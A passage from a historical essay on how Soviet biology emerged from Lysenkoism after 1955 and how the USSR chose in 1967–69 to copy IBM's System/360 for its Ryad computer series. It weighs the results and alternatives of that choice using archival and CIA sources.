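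In the same year two Leningrad botanists and a geneticist, Vladimir Aleksandrov, Daniil Lebedev and Yuri Olenov, organised a collective protest because private letters to the leadership had achieved nothing. Their 21-page memorandum on the state of Soviet biology, sent on 11 October 1955, asked the Party leadership to end Lysenko's dominance. More than 300 scientists signed it or the statements supporting it. Many were biologists, but the signatures of physicists and mathematicians must have worried the Kremlin more. Lev Landau, Igor Tamm and Vitaly Ginzburg would all win Nobel Prizes. Yuli Khariton and Yakov Zeldovich were leading figures in the nuclear weapons programme, and Mstislav Keldysh in the space programme.

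Khrushchev reportedly called the letter outrageous. Vsevolod Stoletov, a supporter of Lysenko in the ministry of higher education, suggested a broad scientific discussion, which he expected Lysenko's side to win. The discussion instead left Lysenko almost alone among scientists. In April 1956 another appeal, the *Letter to the presidium of the Communist party central Committee* (1956), objected to the contempt of Lysenko and his followers for physical and mathematical methods in biology.

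Lysenko lost the presidency of VASKhNIL in 1956, and some of his supporters also lost their posts. *Stamping Out Science, 1948* (Offord, 2021) dates his removal to 1954, which would rule out the letter as a cause, but Borinskaya and colleagues place it after the letter and treat it as a concession to the signatories. Even so, Lysenko remained Khrushchev's personal adviser on agriculture, criticising him was still risky, and *Pravda* did not print the letter until January 1989.

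The more lasting gain was a set of institutions where geneticists could work with some protection. In 1956–57 genetics laboratories opened inside the Academy's physics institutes. Physicists could shelter them because they had their own budgets and the government could not do without them. They also had a practical interest in genetics, since radiation damages genes. Distance gave some protection to the new Institute of Cytology and Genetics in Novosibirsk, nearly 3,000 kilometres from Moscow. Khrushchev still forced out its first director, Nikolai Dubinin, within a few years, but the institute carried on under a successor.

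After 1956 Soviet geneticists had laboratories and salaries again, but they still had little access to schools, agricultural colleges or farms. The lock-in had therefore begun to weaken in research while Lysenko was still powerful, but it lasted several more years in teaching and farm policy.

### The end of his protection

By 1964 Lysenko's standing depended almost entirely on Khrushchev. That June the Academy of Sciences refused to elect Lysenko's associate Nikolai Nuzhdin as a full member after the physicist Andrei Sakharov spoke against him. Lysenko could get a candidate onto the ballot, but academicians voted in secret, so no official could force them to elect that candidate.

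In October the Central Committee removed Khrushchev. Young lists the stagnation of farming since 1958 and the disappointing results of the Virgin Lands campaign among the major charges against him. Lysenko had advised on both farming and the campaign, so Khrushchev's successors had no reason to keep him. In 1965 Lysenko lost his post as director of the Academy's Institute of Genetics, and genetics returned to the general curriculum.

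The ban ended because the Party's leadership changed in October 1964, not because of a new experiment. The evidence against Lysenko had been good for decades, and the discovery of the double helix had made his position look absurd even to people outside biology.

Most of Lysenko's followers kept their posts. They went on running VASKhNIL and headed departments in agricultural colleges and even several universities, where they trained more supporters. Pavel Lobanov, the deputy minister who had chaired the August session, was president of VASKhNIL from 1965 to 1978. The new leaders dropped Lysenko without purging his followers in turn, and Soviet institutes, which received block grants, seldom closed for poor results. Critics also could not easily argue for replacing these people, because the tacit ban on criticising Lysenko lasted until the mid-1980s, and the authorities prosecuted or drove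 abroad some of those who looked into the August session.

### Lysenkoism outside the Soviet Union

After 1948 almost every socialist country required its schools to teach Michurinist biology, using Soviet textbooks or local versions of them. Bulgaria, and soon afterwards China, began prosecuting geneticists. Borinskaya and colleagues show that the countries' paths differed after that.

| Country | Course of the doctrine |
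|---|---|
| East Germany | Little support; one biologist, Georg Schneider, tried almost alone to show the inheritance of acquired characters, in a salamander |
| Hungary | Open criticism and reversal from 1953 |
| Poland | The authorities imposed it at first; articles in its favour vanished from the mass media after 1956 |
| China | Officials rehabilitated genetics in 1956, but scientists of all kinds soon faced persecution again |
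| Czechoslovakia | Most biologists took a negative view by the late 1950s |
| Romania | The doctrine lasted until the mid-1960s |

These countries adopted the doctrine even though they were formally separate states, because Moscow could press all of their governments at once. But each government had its own ministries and academies, so it could change course without a Soviet decree. Hungary began to back out eleven years before Lysenko lost government support in Moscow. Geneticists in the West had carried on in the meantime, so countries that gave up the doctrine could use their finished work. A worldwide treaty on AI might leave no such outside work to draw on.

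This was probably not all independent judgement. The retreats from Lysenkoism in Hungary, Poland and China began in 1953, when Stalin died, or in 1956, when Khrushchev gave his speech denouncing him, and Romania abandoned it at about the same time as the Soviet Union. Local scientists may have supplied the arguments while events in Moscow made it safe to use them. With so few countries, it is hard to separate the two influences.

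China had already rehabilitated genetics when Mao's government adopted several of Lysenko's farming ideas, including very close planting. Offord writes that these methods contributed to the famine of 1959–61, which killed at least 15 million people and perhaps 30 to 40 million. The seizure of grain and the transfer of farm workers to industry also contributed, and nobody can say how many deaths bad agronomy caused. Mao's government could impose close planting on every Chinese farm without Moscow, and the rehabilitation of genetics did not protect them.

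Lysenkoism attracted followers in Japan, though no one there was forced to accept it. Left-wing scientists saw it as the latest science, and resentment of the United States added to its appeal. Specialist journals discussed it seriously until the mid-1950s, and a few enthusiasts kept publishing for another twenty years.

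## How the Soviet Union chose to copy IBM's System/360

While geneticists were getting their laboratories back, Soviet computing had too many rival designs, almost the opposite of the problem genetics had faced. In the mid-1960s, 26 research institutes and design bureaus were developing computers and their storage and input-output equipment, and more than 30 plants were making them. Most leading designers had their own machines, few of which were compatible with one another.

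Customers had to write much of their software themselves. Holland (1967), in *Soviet Cybernetics*, a news digest from the American research institute RAND, reported that the Ministry of the Radio Industry delivered computers without input-output devices, standard programs or compilers, which translate a programming language into machine instructions. The best computers ran reliably for several hundred hours, but the input-output devices broke down nearly every day. Users could not exchange magnetic tapes between machines.

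The country also had few computers. Bodrova and Kalinov's *On the Fate of Computing Equipment Production and Automated Control Systems Creation* reports, from declassified Central Committee files, that the Soviet Union had 1,470 computers in use in 1967, when the United States had more than 40,000. Mstislav Keldysh, who had signed the 1955 letter against Lysenko and was now president of the Academy of Sciences, gave the leadership similar warnings. By his figures, the United States was making 22 times as many computers as the Soviet Union, with 65 times the computing power.

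### Three ways to catch up

*Production of Computing Technology in USSR* (Bodrova, Kalinov and Krasivskaya, 2026) describes three kinds of proposal that scientists and officials sent to the leadership. The country could put all its resources into its own designs, buy the best foreign machines and copy them, or buy licences that came with documentation, equipment and software. The assessments in the files favoured licences as cheaper and faster. But the American embargo ruled out a licence from IBM, so buying one meant finding a European partner.

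The strongest domestic candidate was the Ural series, which Bashir Rameev designed in Penza. Malinovsky (2010), a computer designer in Kiev, gives Rameev's side of the story in *Pioneers of Soviet Computing*, drawing on Rameev's letters and notes. He writes that Rameev's plan for a family of compatible machines appeared a year and a half before a similar publication about System/360. By 1967 Rameev's team was also moving the series to integrated circuits, which put many components on one chip.

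Viktor Przhiyalkovsky, who led the design team in Minsk and later became chief designer of the Unified System, was less impressed by the Urals. He writes on computer-museum.ru that the models were only partly compatible and that the fastest performed 100,000 operations a second. Malinovsky concedes that the Urals had few programs, but thinks more would have been written as the number of users grew.

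Sergei Lebedev's Institute of Precision Mechanics in Moscow had designed the BESM-6, the most advanced Soviet computer of the time. Lebedev doubted that a compatible family was worth building. He argued in comments written for Levin in 1967, which Levin summarises in *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part II)*, that large and small computers would solve different kinds of problem, so nobody would need to move programs between them. That was a sensible view for a designer whose customers did heavy scientific calculation, but it suited factories less well, since a factory might outgrow its first computer and want to keep its payroll programs.

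The ministry looked to France first. President de Gaulle was pursuing a policy independent of Washington, and Soviet officials hoped this would make French companies easier to deal with than American ones. The French never made a workable proposal. The British company ICL and the German company Siemens were more promising. Both made computers under licence from RCA, an American rival of IBM, and these machines shared most of their instructions with System/360.

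Soviet engineers needed no licence to reproduce the System/360 architecture, because patents did not cover architectures. They could design their own circuits to carry out IBM's instructions.

### The commission of January 1967

The 1966 state plan called for a preliminary design for a new series of computers named Ryad, meaning "row". Mikhail Sulim, who ran the radio ministry's computer directorate and had once been Lebedev's deputy, set the requirements. He wanted compatible machines with speeds from 10,000 to a million operations a second, the fastest of which would be ten times faster than the fastest Ural. The requirements did not specify a foreign model.

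Lebedev's institute got the job first. In the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part I)*, Vladimir Levin, who later led the preliminary design, writes that the institute produced a report of about fifty pages, sceptical of both System/360 and compatibility, and then did little more. He says the ministry complained that the report's authors had no interest in creating such a series. Rameev's team might have stepped in, but according to Levin it was overloaded with its existing machines and took little part in the discussions in Moscow.

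That left the debate to people who favoured IBM's approach, especially mathematicians at the Academy's Institute of Applied Mathematics and engineers at Levin's design bureau. On 27 January 1967 a joint commission of the Academy and the State Committee for Science and Technology, chaired by the mathematician Anatoly Dorodnitsyn, recommended IBM's architecture.

The commission's stated reason was IBM's existing software, which Soviet organisations expected to obtain. The CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* suggests that the Soviet Union also hoped to save time and money. The Institute of Applied Mathematics found that programs for System/360 took up between a third and two-thirds of the memory that similar programs needed on the BESM-6 or the Vesna, another Soviet computer. This favoured System/360 because memory was scarce, but the institute was one of the plan's strongest supporters.

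IBM's eight-bit byte was another attraction. It can represent 256 characters, compared with 64 for the BESM-6's six bits. Przhiyalkovsky's main concern was exchanging data with the IBM machines that dominated the Western market. The longer units required more circuitry, but the designers expected integrated circuits to make up for that.

Some engineers wanted to improve IBM's design while copying it. Levin objected that every designer had different improvements in mind. Even a small improvement could also stop IBM's operating system from working, because an operating system, the program that runs a computer's other programs, relies on the exact behaviour of the machine's instructions. The applications that the Soviet Union hoped to gain by copying IBM would then fail too. The commission therefore called for an exact copy.

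Levin also argued more broadly that Soviet designers had little experience of how customers used computers, so a new architecture would have been largely guesswork, whereas several large foreign companies had settled on much the same design. He also writes that nobody in the Soviet Union was seriously trying to create original system software. That is overstated, since Malinovsky quotes an official act, signed by Dorodnitsyn, approving an original operating system for the Ural series.

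Przhiyalkovsky recalls that practically everyone supported the recommendation and that nobody proposed an alternative. Malinovsky, who dates the meeting to 26 January, records one opponent, Viktor Glushkov, who headed the cybernetics institute in Kiev. Glushkov was willing to learn from foreign designs but objected to copying a whole system that was already several years old. Both accounts can be right if Glushkov objected without proposing another design.

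In October, he and Rameev did propose an alternative to the radio ministry: a series based on Soviet experience that would also take account of foreign work. They warned that System/360's architecture would be obsolete in the 1970s, but IBM built its next line, System/370, on the same architecture. They also warned, more plausibly, that copying would keep Soviet designers from using new principles of their own.

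By then the design was well advanced. The ministry had put Levin's bureau in charge in February and given it six months. The bureau's seven-volume report, ready that summer, proposed four models with speeds from about 20,000 to 2 million operations a second. Dorodnitsyn's commission, which had recommended IBM's architecture, also judged the project based on it. It approved the design and, two years later, inspected the Soviet part of the work.

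### The decree of December 1967

On 30 December 1967 the government ordered the radio ministry, in decree No. 1180-420, to develop and mass-produce the Ryad computers. Historians and former designers have often described the decree as the end of independent Soviet computing. *Minding the Gap* (Cappiello, 2010), a thesis on Western export controls, argues that ministers voted to divert resources from domestic research to foreign licences and hardware.

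The text of the decree does not support that reading. It was secret, and researchers gained access to it only in 2025. Bodrova, Kalinov and Krasivskaya (2025), in *The Decree of the Council of Ministers of the USSR*, found that it set out a large expansion of domestic production. Soviet plants were to make 4,291 computers between 1968 and 1970, including the BESM-6 and models from the Ural and Minsk series. The annual value of computing equipment was to rise from 432 million roubles to 758 million over the same period. The radio ministry alone was to get 15 new plants and institutes and rebuild or enlarge 18 others.

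The foreign purchases in the decree were much smaller. The decree set aside 3–4 million roubles in foreign currency for samples of chip-making equipment and required officials to negotiate licences for certain high-performance peripheral devices. The government was adding a copied series to its existing machines and had no plan to stop making those machines. Bodrova and colleagues still regard the copying as the cause of a gradual decline in Soviet designs, though the decree did not order that decline.

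The ministry did not get everything it wanted either. Sulim planned a large research centre in Moscow that would lead the project and absorb Lebedev's institute and another computing institute. Przhiyalkovsky, in *The Scientific Research Center for Electronic Computer Technology*, writes that neither institute was interested in merging. Levin says Sulim could neither persuade nor force them. Lebedev kept his institute and its customers, although he had lost the argument over Ryad.

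The new centre therefore began with 460 people from Levin's bureau, only five of them mathematicians or logicians. It was very short of software experts, even though the project's main purpose was to run IBM's software. Late in 1968, under pressure from Party and military officials, the ministry merged the centre with a military computing institute that had nearly 1,700 employees. The institute's director, Sergei Krutovskikh, became chief designer of the whole series. Rameev became one of his deputies and took charge of software.

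### East Germany and the other partners

The Soviet Union's allies joined the project in 1968, when East Germany was already copying an IBM machine. Malinovsky writes that Bulgaria, Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia opposed an exact copy. An agreement they signed that August allowed changes to the foreign design, with "an accepted degree of compatibility". Przhiyalkovsky remembers less resistance. He recalls that most partners accepted IBM's architecture, though Hungary wanted to include a design of its own and Czechoslovakia wanted some instructions from the ICL and Siemens machines.

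In January 1969 the council of chief designers compromised by adopting IBM's architecture for the main series but letting Hungary and Czechoslovakia each build one model incompatible with it. In July the partners approved a schedule for seven computers and sixty types of peripheral equipment. Changing the architecture would now disrupt work in several countries as well as in Moscow.

### Rameev's challenge

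Rameev proposed such a change only a month or two later, when Dorodnitsyn's commission came to inspect the project. He wanted to replace IBM's architecture with the one ICL and Siemens used. Two years earlier he had argued for a series based on Soviet designs, but the 1969 dispute was about which foreign model to follow.

ICL's System 4 and IBM's System/360 had the same instructions for ordinary programs. They differed in their privileged instructions, which only an operating system may use, so following ICL would have meant using a different operating system. The larger difference was that the Soviet Union could get help from ICL, which wanted an ally against IBM. By September 1969, ICL had offered full documentation of its System 4 computers, specialists to help with development, and joint work on the next generation. The Soviet Union had no such relationship with IBM.

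In September Dorodnitsyn told the State Committee for Science and Technology that Soviet software was at about the level the Americans had reached in 1960. Standard programs for factories and offices hardly existed. This was a strong reason to use foreign software, but it did not settle whether to use IBM's or ICL's.

The radio minister, Valery Kalmykov, called a meeting on 18 December 1969 to decide. Rameev took the minutes, which Malinovsky reproduces.

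| Speaker | Position | Main argument |
|---|---|---|
| Sulim, now deputy radio minister | ICL | ICL would supply documents and training; IBM's operating system would take 2,200 person-years to master |
| Dorodnitsyn | ICL | Mastering IBM's larger operating system would take at least four years |
| Lebedev | ICL | IBM's architecture would not suit the most powerful computers |
| Mikhail Rakovsky, deputy chairman of Gosplan | ICL | The offer was worth accepting despite the trouble it would cause with East Germany |
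| Krutovskikh | IBM | A change would delay the technical documents by at least a year and a half |
| Przhiyalkovsky | IBM | The engineers had already done much of the detailed design |
| Mikhail Shura-Bura, Institute of Applied Mathematics | IBM | IBM's system software was better |
| Keldysh | No to ICL for now | The two sides should work together on the next generation instead |

Kalmykov said the greater advantage was direct contact with ICL and the prospect of joint work on the next generation of computers. He then ruled out working with ICL and told those at the meeting to ask the East Germans for more help.

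Rameev had lost the argument, so his notes may favour his own side. But they record Krutovskikh's remark that every developer except Rameev opposed the change, and Przhiyalkovsky's separate account gives a similar list of opponents. Nobody in the notes called for a wholly Soviet architecture. Keldysh came closest when he said the country should buy licences and design its own machines, or it would only repeat what others had done.

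Dorodnitsyn had chaired the commission that recommended IBM's architecture, but he was now arguing for ICL. By this time the project had staff, drawings, foreign partners and a schedule, and the case for staying with IBM relied heavily on that finished work. Przhiyalkovsky estimated that switching would set the project back a year to a year and a half, and he hoped to have the smaller of IBM's two operating systems running by 1971. By his own later account, customers received both systems only from 1973, so Dorodnitsyn's estimate of four years was about right. ICL's software might have arrived late too, but Soviet engineers could have consulted its authors.

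Levin dismisses the quarrel as a personal one within a small circle, and says the choice hardly mattered because the systems were so alike. He also says the government did not provide the foreign currency for an ICL or Siemens licence in time. But if the systems were so alike, the supplier's support mattered even more. Levin argues that System/360 was well documented, and that Soviet bookshops even sold translated IBM manuals. But Przhiyalkovsky, who also defends the choice, writes that the designers lacked proper documentation and working IBM machines. In the second part of his essay, Levin himself reports that the Moscow centre did not have a System/360 running until 1971, and that the machine was second-hand.

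One American source puts the decision much earlier. Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, recalled that a senior Academy official had leaked a decision to follow System/360 about ten years before. That would have been around the time IBM announced the system. The leak probably reflected early interest rather than a firm decision, since the ministry was still considering other designs in 1966 and 1967.

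### The departures and the archives

Rameev left the project for a post at the State Committee for Science and Technology. Sulim resigned as deputy minister and became director of a computing institute. Malinovsky describes the resignation as a protest and quotes Sulim's later judgement that "of the two possible paths of development, we chose the wrong one". Sulim was regretting the lost partnership with European companies, though Cappiello uses the remark to criticise the abandonment of Soviet research.

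In *How IBM Won* (2025), the archival historians Bodrova and Kalinov also criticize the decision, blaming ministries that put their own interests first and leaders who failed to see how important the computer industry was. They conclude that the authorities ignored the alternatives leading scientists had proposed. That is too strong for 1969, when Lebedev and Dorodnitsyn put their case directly to the minister and another scientist, Shura-Bura, argued against them. The conclusion fits 1967 better, because the government issued its decree about two months after Glushkov and Rameev's letter and kept the copied design. Even so, the ministry later gave Rameev a senior post in the project. The files on how officials prepared the decree are still closed, so historians cannot yet tell how seriously anyone considered the letter.

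## What the copying delivered and what it displaced

The Unified System started badly. The plan for 1971 called for 20 ES-1020s, the smallest Soviet model in the series, but the radio ministry built only five. In 1972 organisations under the instrument-making ministry received six more but could not use any of them because they came without software. Bodrova and colleagues found these cases in reports from the time by state planners and the State Committee for Science and Technology.

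The ES-1020 also cost one and a half times as much as the Minsk-32, an older Soviet machine that was faster. The ES-1020 replaced the Minsk-32's individual transistors with integrated circuits, which cost well above world prices and reached the computer makers six to eight months late. So the high price probably had more to do with Soviet chips than with IBM's architecture. By 1969 the government had also cut spending on new computer plants to little more than a third of the planned amount, and in 1971 six of twelve planned plants had no funding.

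The CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computers* (1977) estimated that the whole bloc built about 1,700 machines in 1971–75, only 10 to 15 percent of what planners had expected. That percentage is uncertain because the planners never published a target, and the CIA inferred one from a hint by Mikhail Rakovsky of Gosplan that 12,000 to 15,000 machines would be available. But the output estimate was probably too high. The CIA credited the Soviet Union alone with 1,370 machines, while Przhiyalkovsky, the series' former chief designer, later counted 1,025 for the Soviet Union and Bulgaria together.

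The machines also fell short of their design goals, especially in memory. The CIA compared the goals with what customers typically received:

| Model | Planned speed (thousand operations a second) | Actual speed | Planned memory (thousand characters) | Typical memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ES-1010 (Hungary) | 10 | 5–7 | 64 | 16 |
| ES-1020 | 20 | 15–17 | 256 | 64 |
| ES-1030 | 100 | 60–70 | 512 | 128 |
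| ES-1040 (East Germany) | 380 | 250–300 | 1,024 | 256 |

The small memories mattered because the Soviet Union had copied IBM to use IBM's programs. Many of those programs needed more memory and disk space than the Soviet machines had. Others needed changes before they would run, because the Soviet operating system did not exactly match IBM's.

### Access to IBM's programs

Hungarian programmers tried and failed to run a System/360 program on an ES-1020, according to the CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers* (1980). But East Germany's ES-1040 loaded an unmodified IBM operating system and ran application programs without trouble. The East Germans had taken an IBM machine apart and measured it, and they could get parts from the West. The work still took at least 7,000 person-years.

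Soviet circuits differed from IBM's, so Soviet programmers had to write the microprograms from scratch. These are the lowest layer of software, which turns each instruction into steps the circuits can carry out. The programmers then adapted IBM's operating systems, which Western experts whom the CIA consulted judged took the bloc about as long as IBM had needed to write them. The work was tedious, and the programmers had little experience of assembling and testing a large system. The commands stayed in English, so some computer operators worked with a dictionary beside them.

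Copying therefore saved little or no time on operating systems. The Soviet Union gained more from the application software that IBM's customers had built up, although not all of this gain depended on IBM's architecture. More and more application programs were written in languages such as FORTRAN and COBOL, which a compiler can translate for almost any machine, so a Soviet design with good compilers could have run some of them too. Programs written directly in IBM's instructions would have needed rewriting.

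Access to software did improve, and by the mid-1980s the bloc was using most of the system software IBM had released before 1978. Programmers in Czechoslovakia and Hungary also produced DOS-3.1. Przhiyalkovsky, writing on computer-museum.ru, calls it wholly original, but the CIA thought it was similar to an IBM system and noted that the Czechoslovaks were testing it on an IBM computer. A later Soviet system, OS-7, let each user work as if on a separate computer, but many government organisations ran IBM's own systems instead.

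### Later output and the distance from IBM

Production rose sharply after 1975. Przhiyalkovsky's figures on computer-museum.ru show more than 5,000 machines built in each of the next three five-year periods and 16,919 in all, counting only Soviet and Bulgarian output. The most common model was the ES-1022, with 3,828 built, almost as many as all the Minsk computers of the previous generation combined.

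These totals show that the programme recovered from its first five years. It gave Soviet organisations their first large range of machines that shared programs, storage units and a national repair service. The totals do not prove that IBM's architecture was a good choice, because the government built new plants for the series, which would have increased output under any design.

The Soviet machines stayed well behind IBM's. The first series, Ryad-1, followed System/360, and Ryad-2 followed System/370. Each reached customers seven to eight years after its IBM counterpart, according to the CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985). The analysts added about four years to that lag for ordinary users, to allow for the Soviet machines' smaller numbers, lower quality and poorer value.

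A CIA paper that appears to predate Ryad production already placed Soviet computer design at least a generation behind American design. So copying did not cause the gap, but it also failed to close it. In 1980 the CIA expected the gap to widen, because the bloc had committed itself to matching whatever IBM did next.

In the early 1980s IBM extended its architecture so that programs could use far more memory. Soviet designers could not match this in their most powerful machines with the chips they had, and they cancelled most of the second half of the Ryad-3 programme. A single Soviet machine with part of the extended architecture, the ES-1181, passed its tests in 1995, four years after the Soviet Union dissolved.

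### What happened to the Soviet designs

The Unified System took over the factories of most of its domestic rivals. The plant in Minsk moved its workers and equipment from the Minsk-32 to the ES-1020 and had stopped making the older machine by the end of 1975. Kazan switched from the M-222, another Soviet computer, to the ES-1030. Engineers at the Penza plant, where Rameev's Urals came from, later helped design the ES-1052. Production of the last Ural series had reached only 325 machines.

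The ES project was meant to free users from rewriting their programs, but thousands of Minsk-32 users first had to rewrite theirs once more for the new machines. Conversion was slow, and in 1977 the CIA reported that many programs still did not run on them. Designers in Minsk eventually added software that let an ES computer imitate a Minsk-32.

Lebedev's institute fared much better. Factories built the BESM-6 from 1967 to 1983 and sold 454, so production continued for sixteen years after the decree that supposedly ended Soviet computer design. Lebedev's successor, Vsevolod Burtsev, developed the Elbrus machines there during the 1970s. Émigrés often told the CIA that Elbrus was for missile defence, and the agency estimated that factories had built between five and ten a year since 1979. Its designers organised its memory and instructions much like those of an American computer, the Burroughs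 B-6700, so Elbrus was not entirely Soviet in design.

Burtsev's institute was a refuge, and Elbrus eventually got priority over the official series for scarce parts. After 1989 the Micron plant made its most advanced custom chips only for an Elbrus supercomputer, which delayed the ES-1181.

The Unified System took over ordinary civilian data processing in the Soviet Union but left much other computing to different designs. Estimates of its share depend on what is counted. Przhiyalkovsky puts it at about 72 percent of Soviet computers in 1979. That seems too high for machines in use, since about 5,500 older general-purpose computers were still due to be retired by 1985, so it may describe production. The CIA put the series at 17 percent of the value of Soviet computer output in 1975, but that output included military machines and computers that control factory equipment.

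The copying spread beyond IBM's mainframe architecture. In 1974 the Comecon partners began a joint line of small computers, whose most popular models followed the American PDP-11. In 1986 the Soviet government ordered about a million personal computers compatible with the IBM PC. The Minsk factory built about 116,000 of them.

The lock-in was strong for civilian mainframes. The state had chosen one architecture by decree, and the Ural and Minsk lines had lost their factories. By the end of the 1970s, users' programs had given the authorities another reason to keep that architecture. The chief designers expected the series' customers to have application programs worth $10–12 billion, and they estimated that the software written for IBM's architecture worldwide was worth $200 billion. They decided to keep the next series compatible even though this would cost more.

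Events after 1991 support this. Ministries could no longer tell Russian factories and banks which computers to buy, yet about 1,500 users replaced their ES machines with cheap second-hand IBM 4381s, and about 100 bought newer IBM mainframes. Companies that grew out of the programme's Moscow centre moved old ES programs onto IBM hardware. These customers chose to stay with the architecture, although the cost of rewriting their programs limited their alternatives. They could move to real IBM machines only because the copies had been faithful enough.

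The lock-in was weak for scientific, military and very fast computers. Even for civilian mainframes, the copying only partly met the definition of lock-in, because it is much less clear than in genetics that the evidence had turned against it. Lysenko's wheat had failed in the field, but no comparable result had refuted IBM's architecture, which most of the world's mainframe users had also adopted.

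### Six governments and one series

Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Hungary, Poland and the Soviet Union ran the programme jointly from 1969, and Cuba and Romania joined in 1973–74. An Intergovernmental Commission on Computing Machinery, which had the rank of a ministry, was in charge. Under it, a Council of Chief Designers settled technical questions. The partners had seats and could object, but the commission's permanent chairman was always a deputy chairman of Gosplan, the Soviet planning agency, and a Soviet engineer always headed the council.

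Each country took responsibility for certain machines and equipment.

| Country | Main tasks in the first series |
|---|---|
| Soviet Union | ES-1020 with Bulgaria, ES-1030 with Poland, and the larger ES-1050 and ES-1060 |
| East Germany | ES-1040 |
| Bulgaria | ES-1020 production, disk and tape storage |
| Poland | ES-1030 production, which had yielded one prototype by 1975; printers |
| Hungary | ES-1010, from a French design under licence |
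| Czechoslovakia | ES-1021, only partly compatible with IBM's architecture |

The Hungarian and Czechoslovak machines were the compromise of January 1969. They could share printers and storage units with the rest of the series but could not run all its programs. Hungary sold about 80 percent of its small ES-1010s to the Soviet Union, where they could prepare data for larger machines. Czechoslovakia's ES-1021 found few buyers, even at home. An exception to the common standard could therefore succeed, provided it did a job the other machines did not.

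Poland had more to lose because its Elwro company in Wrocław had signed a contract with the British firm ICT (later ICL) in 1967 and made the successful Odra computers under licence. Sikora (2019), in *The Polish Road to RIAD*, uses Polish government files to show that Moscow began talks on a common system at the same time as this contract. Poland joined reluctantly between 1969 and 1971, giving up much of its freedom to run its own computer industry. The CIA reported in 1977 that Moscow was pressing Poland to do more for the joint series, which made it harder to sell Odras in Eastern Europe.

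At its first session, the Council of Chief Designers gave Soviet military inspectors the final say on designs, over sharp objections from Hungary, Czechoslovakia and the Minsk design team. Every piece of equipment had to survive shocks of 15 times the force of gravity along every axis. Przhiyalkovsky acknowledges on computer-museum.ru that the inspectors improved reliability and kept military and civilian models compatible, but he thinks the drawbacks were greater. The military requirements made the machines heavier, more expensive and slower to develop. The defence ministry bought no more than a fifth of them, so civilian customers in several countries were paying for a standard set by the Soviet military.

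The programme's own administrators complained as well. In November 1971 A. S. Frolov, who directed its coordination centre, wrote to the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev. He reported that partner countries were using Western chips and licences without telling one another, and often paying for them with exports of the new equipment. He feared these exports would leave too few computers for the bloc itself. IBM, meanwhile, was offering Czechoslovakia reconditioned System/360s at a quarter of their original price. Frolov blamed Rakovsky, the commission's chairman, for interfering in the centre's internal affairs while leaving important questions undecided. His account gives only one side of a quarrel, but the Central Committee took it seriously enough to order a review within a month.

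Joint work went well when the partners could divide a project into parts and build each at home. Multinational teams working in one place mostly failed. The partners also kept duplicating one another's equipment. They had no agreed exchange rates, so they argued over prices and sometimes settled under Soviet pressure. Przhiyalkovsky says this was why some countries were losing interest by the 1980s.

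The most useful work of the programme's early years broke its rules. Around 1974 Polish engineers in Wrocław finished the ES-1032 outside the council's plans. They used a full set of American Texas Instruments chips, although the rules banned foreign parts without a Soviet equivalent. The processor, memory and data channels fitted in one cabinet, while comparable Soviet machines needed three. After an argument that reached the highest Soviet planning and military bodies, the council admitted the ES-1032 to the series and rewrote many of its standards. The Soviet Union never imported the machine, but its example pushed Soviet designers to develop the ES-1022 and ES-1033, two of the most popular models.

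Poland could do this because it still had its own design team and factory and could buy parts from the West. If the council had been able to stop the project at the start, Soviet designers would have had no working example of what a machine with better components could do.

### Was copying a mistake?

The best-known condemnation comes from Edsger Dijkstra, a Dutch programming pioneer. In *An Interview With Edsger W. Dijkstra* (Frana and Misa, 2010), he recalls a 1969 NATO conference in Rome where he called the Soviet decision to make an exact copy of System/360 "the greatest American victory in the Cold War".

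Dijkstra said this before the first ES computer existed, so he was judging IBM's design rather than the results of copying it. He thought System/360 handled input and output badly and that IBM never got its main operating system right. He may have been right on both points, but American companies were using the same machines and operating system, so these faults alone cannot explain why Soviet users did worse.

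Malinovsky regrets the lost chance to develop Soviet designs and work with European companies, and Bodrova and colleagues blame the copying for the decline of Soviet designs. Both arguments could hold even if IBM's architecture was good, because a country that waits for a foreign machine before starting its own will always be late, and its engineers will get little practice in deciding what a computer should do.

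Defenders of the copying answer that many Western companies made the same choice. RCA and its licensees, Siemens and ICL, had largely followed System/360. In the mid-1970s Amdahl, Fujitsu and Hitachi began making machines that ran System/370 software. According to Przhiyalkovsky, about 85 percent of general-purpose computers in the West used IBM's architecture by the end of that decade, though he was the Soviet programme's longest-serving chief designer and had reason to defend it.

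From 1976, Amdahl and Fujitsu built computers that ran IBM's programs but used custom chips of about 100 logic gates each, which Przhiyalkovsky says IBM did not yet have. Adopting another company's architecture therefore does not force a manufacturer to build slow or outdated machines.

The comparison has limits, though, because each Western company risked its own money, and customers who disliked IBM's architecture could buy from competitors that kept their own, such as Burroughs and DEC, the maker of the PDP-11. Western experience shows that copying IBM was a sensible bet for a computer maker, but not that a country should make the same bet for nearly all its civilian mainframes at once.

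The defenders of the copying have the better evidence on hardware quality. The Polish ES-1032 and the Soviet ES-1033 shared an architecture and ran at similar speeds, 180,000 and 200,000 operations a second. But the Polish machine was ready two years earlier and needed little more than half the power, because it used American chips.

Elbrus had its own architecture but relied on the same Soviet electronics industry, and it was also late. The first American commercial supercomputer reached its customer in 1976, and the CIA expected no Soviet equivalent before 1985. The comparison is imperfect, since a supercomputer is harder to build than a payroll machine. Still, if IBM's architecture had been the main obstacle, a well-funded project that didn't use it would probably have done better.

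Disk drives support the same conclusion. In 1985 the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union was about ten years behind in magnetic disks, a longer lag than for mainframes. Any large data-processing system needs fast disks, so a Soviet-designed architecture would have faced the same limit.

The electronics industry long refused to make large custom chips for the series, because a plant could not profit from making hundreds of different types in small batches. When the Moscow centre had an experimental machine with such chips, the ES-1087 of 1988, the Penza plant declined to produce it, citing a lack of money and equipment.

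The critics have a stronger case on software and design experience. The Soviet Union chose IBM to save programming effort, then spent years adapting IBM's operating systems without the company's help. The radio ministry discussed cooperation with IBM between 1975 and 1979, but the US government never approved it, and the talks ended after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Soviet engineers kept designing circuits and processors, since no ES machine exactly duplicated an IBM model, but they had little chance to practise designing an architecture and its system software. This loss of design experience is plausible, but nobody has measured it.

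Anyone who calls the copying a mistake has to say what the Soviet Union should have done instead, and the two main alternatives require different evidence. The case for a series based on the Ural would have to show that Soviet programmers could have written enough software for factories and offices with the same unreliable chips, disks and reduced budget. The BESM-6 would not be enough evidence, because although it was an excellent machine for scientists, its software was incompatible with most other computers.

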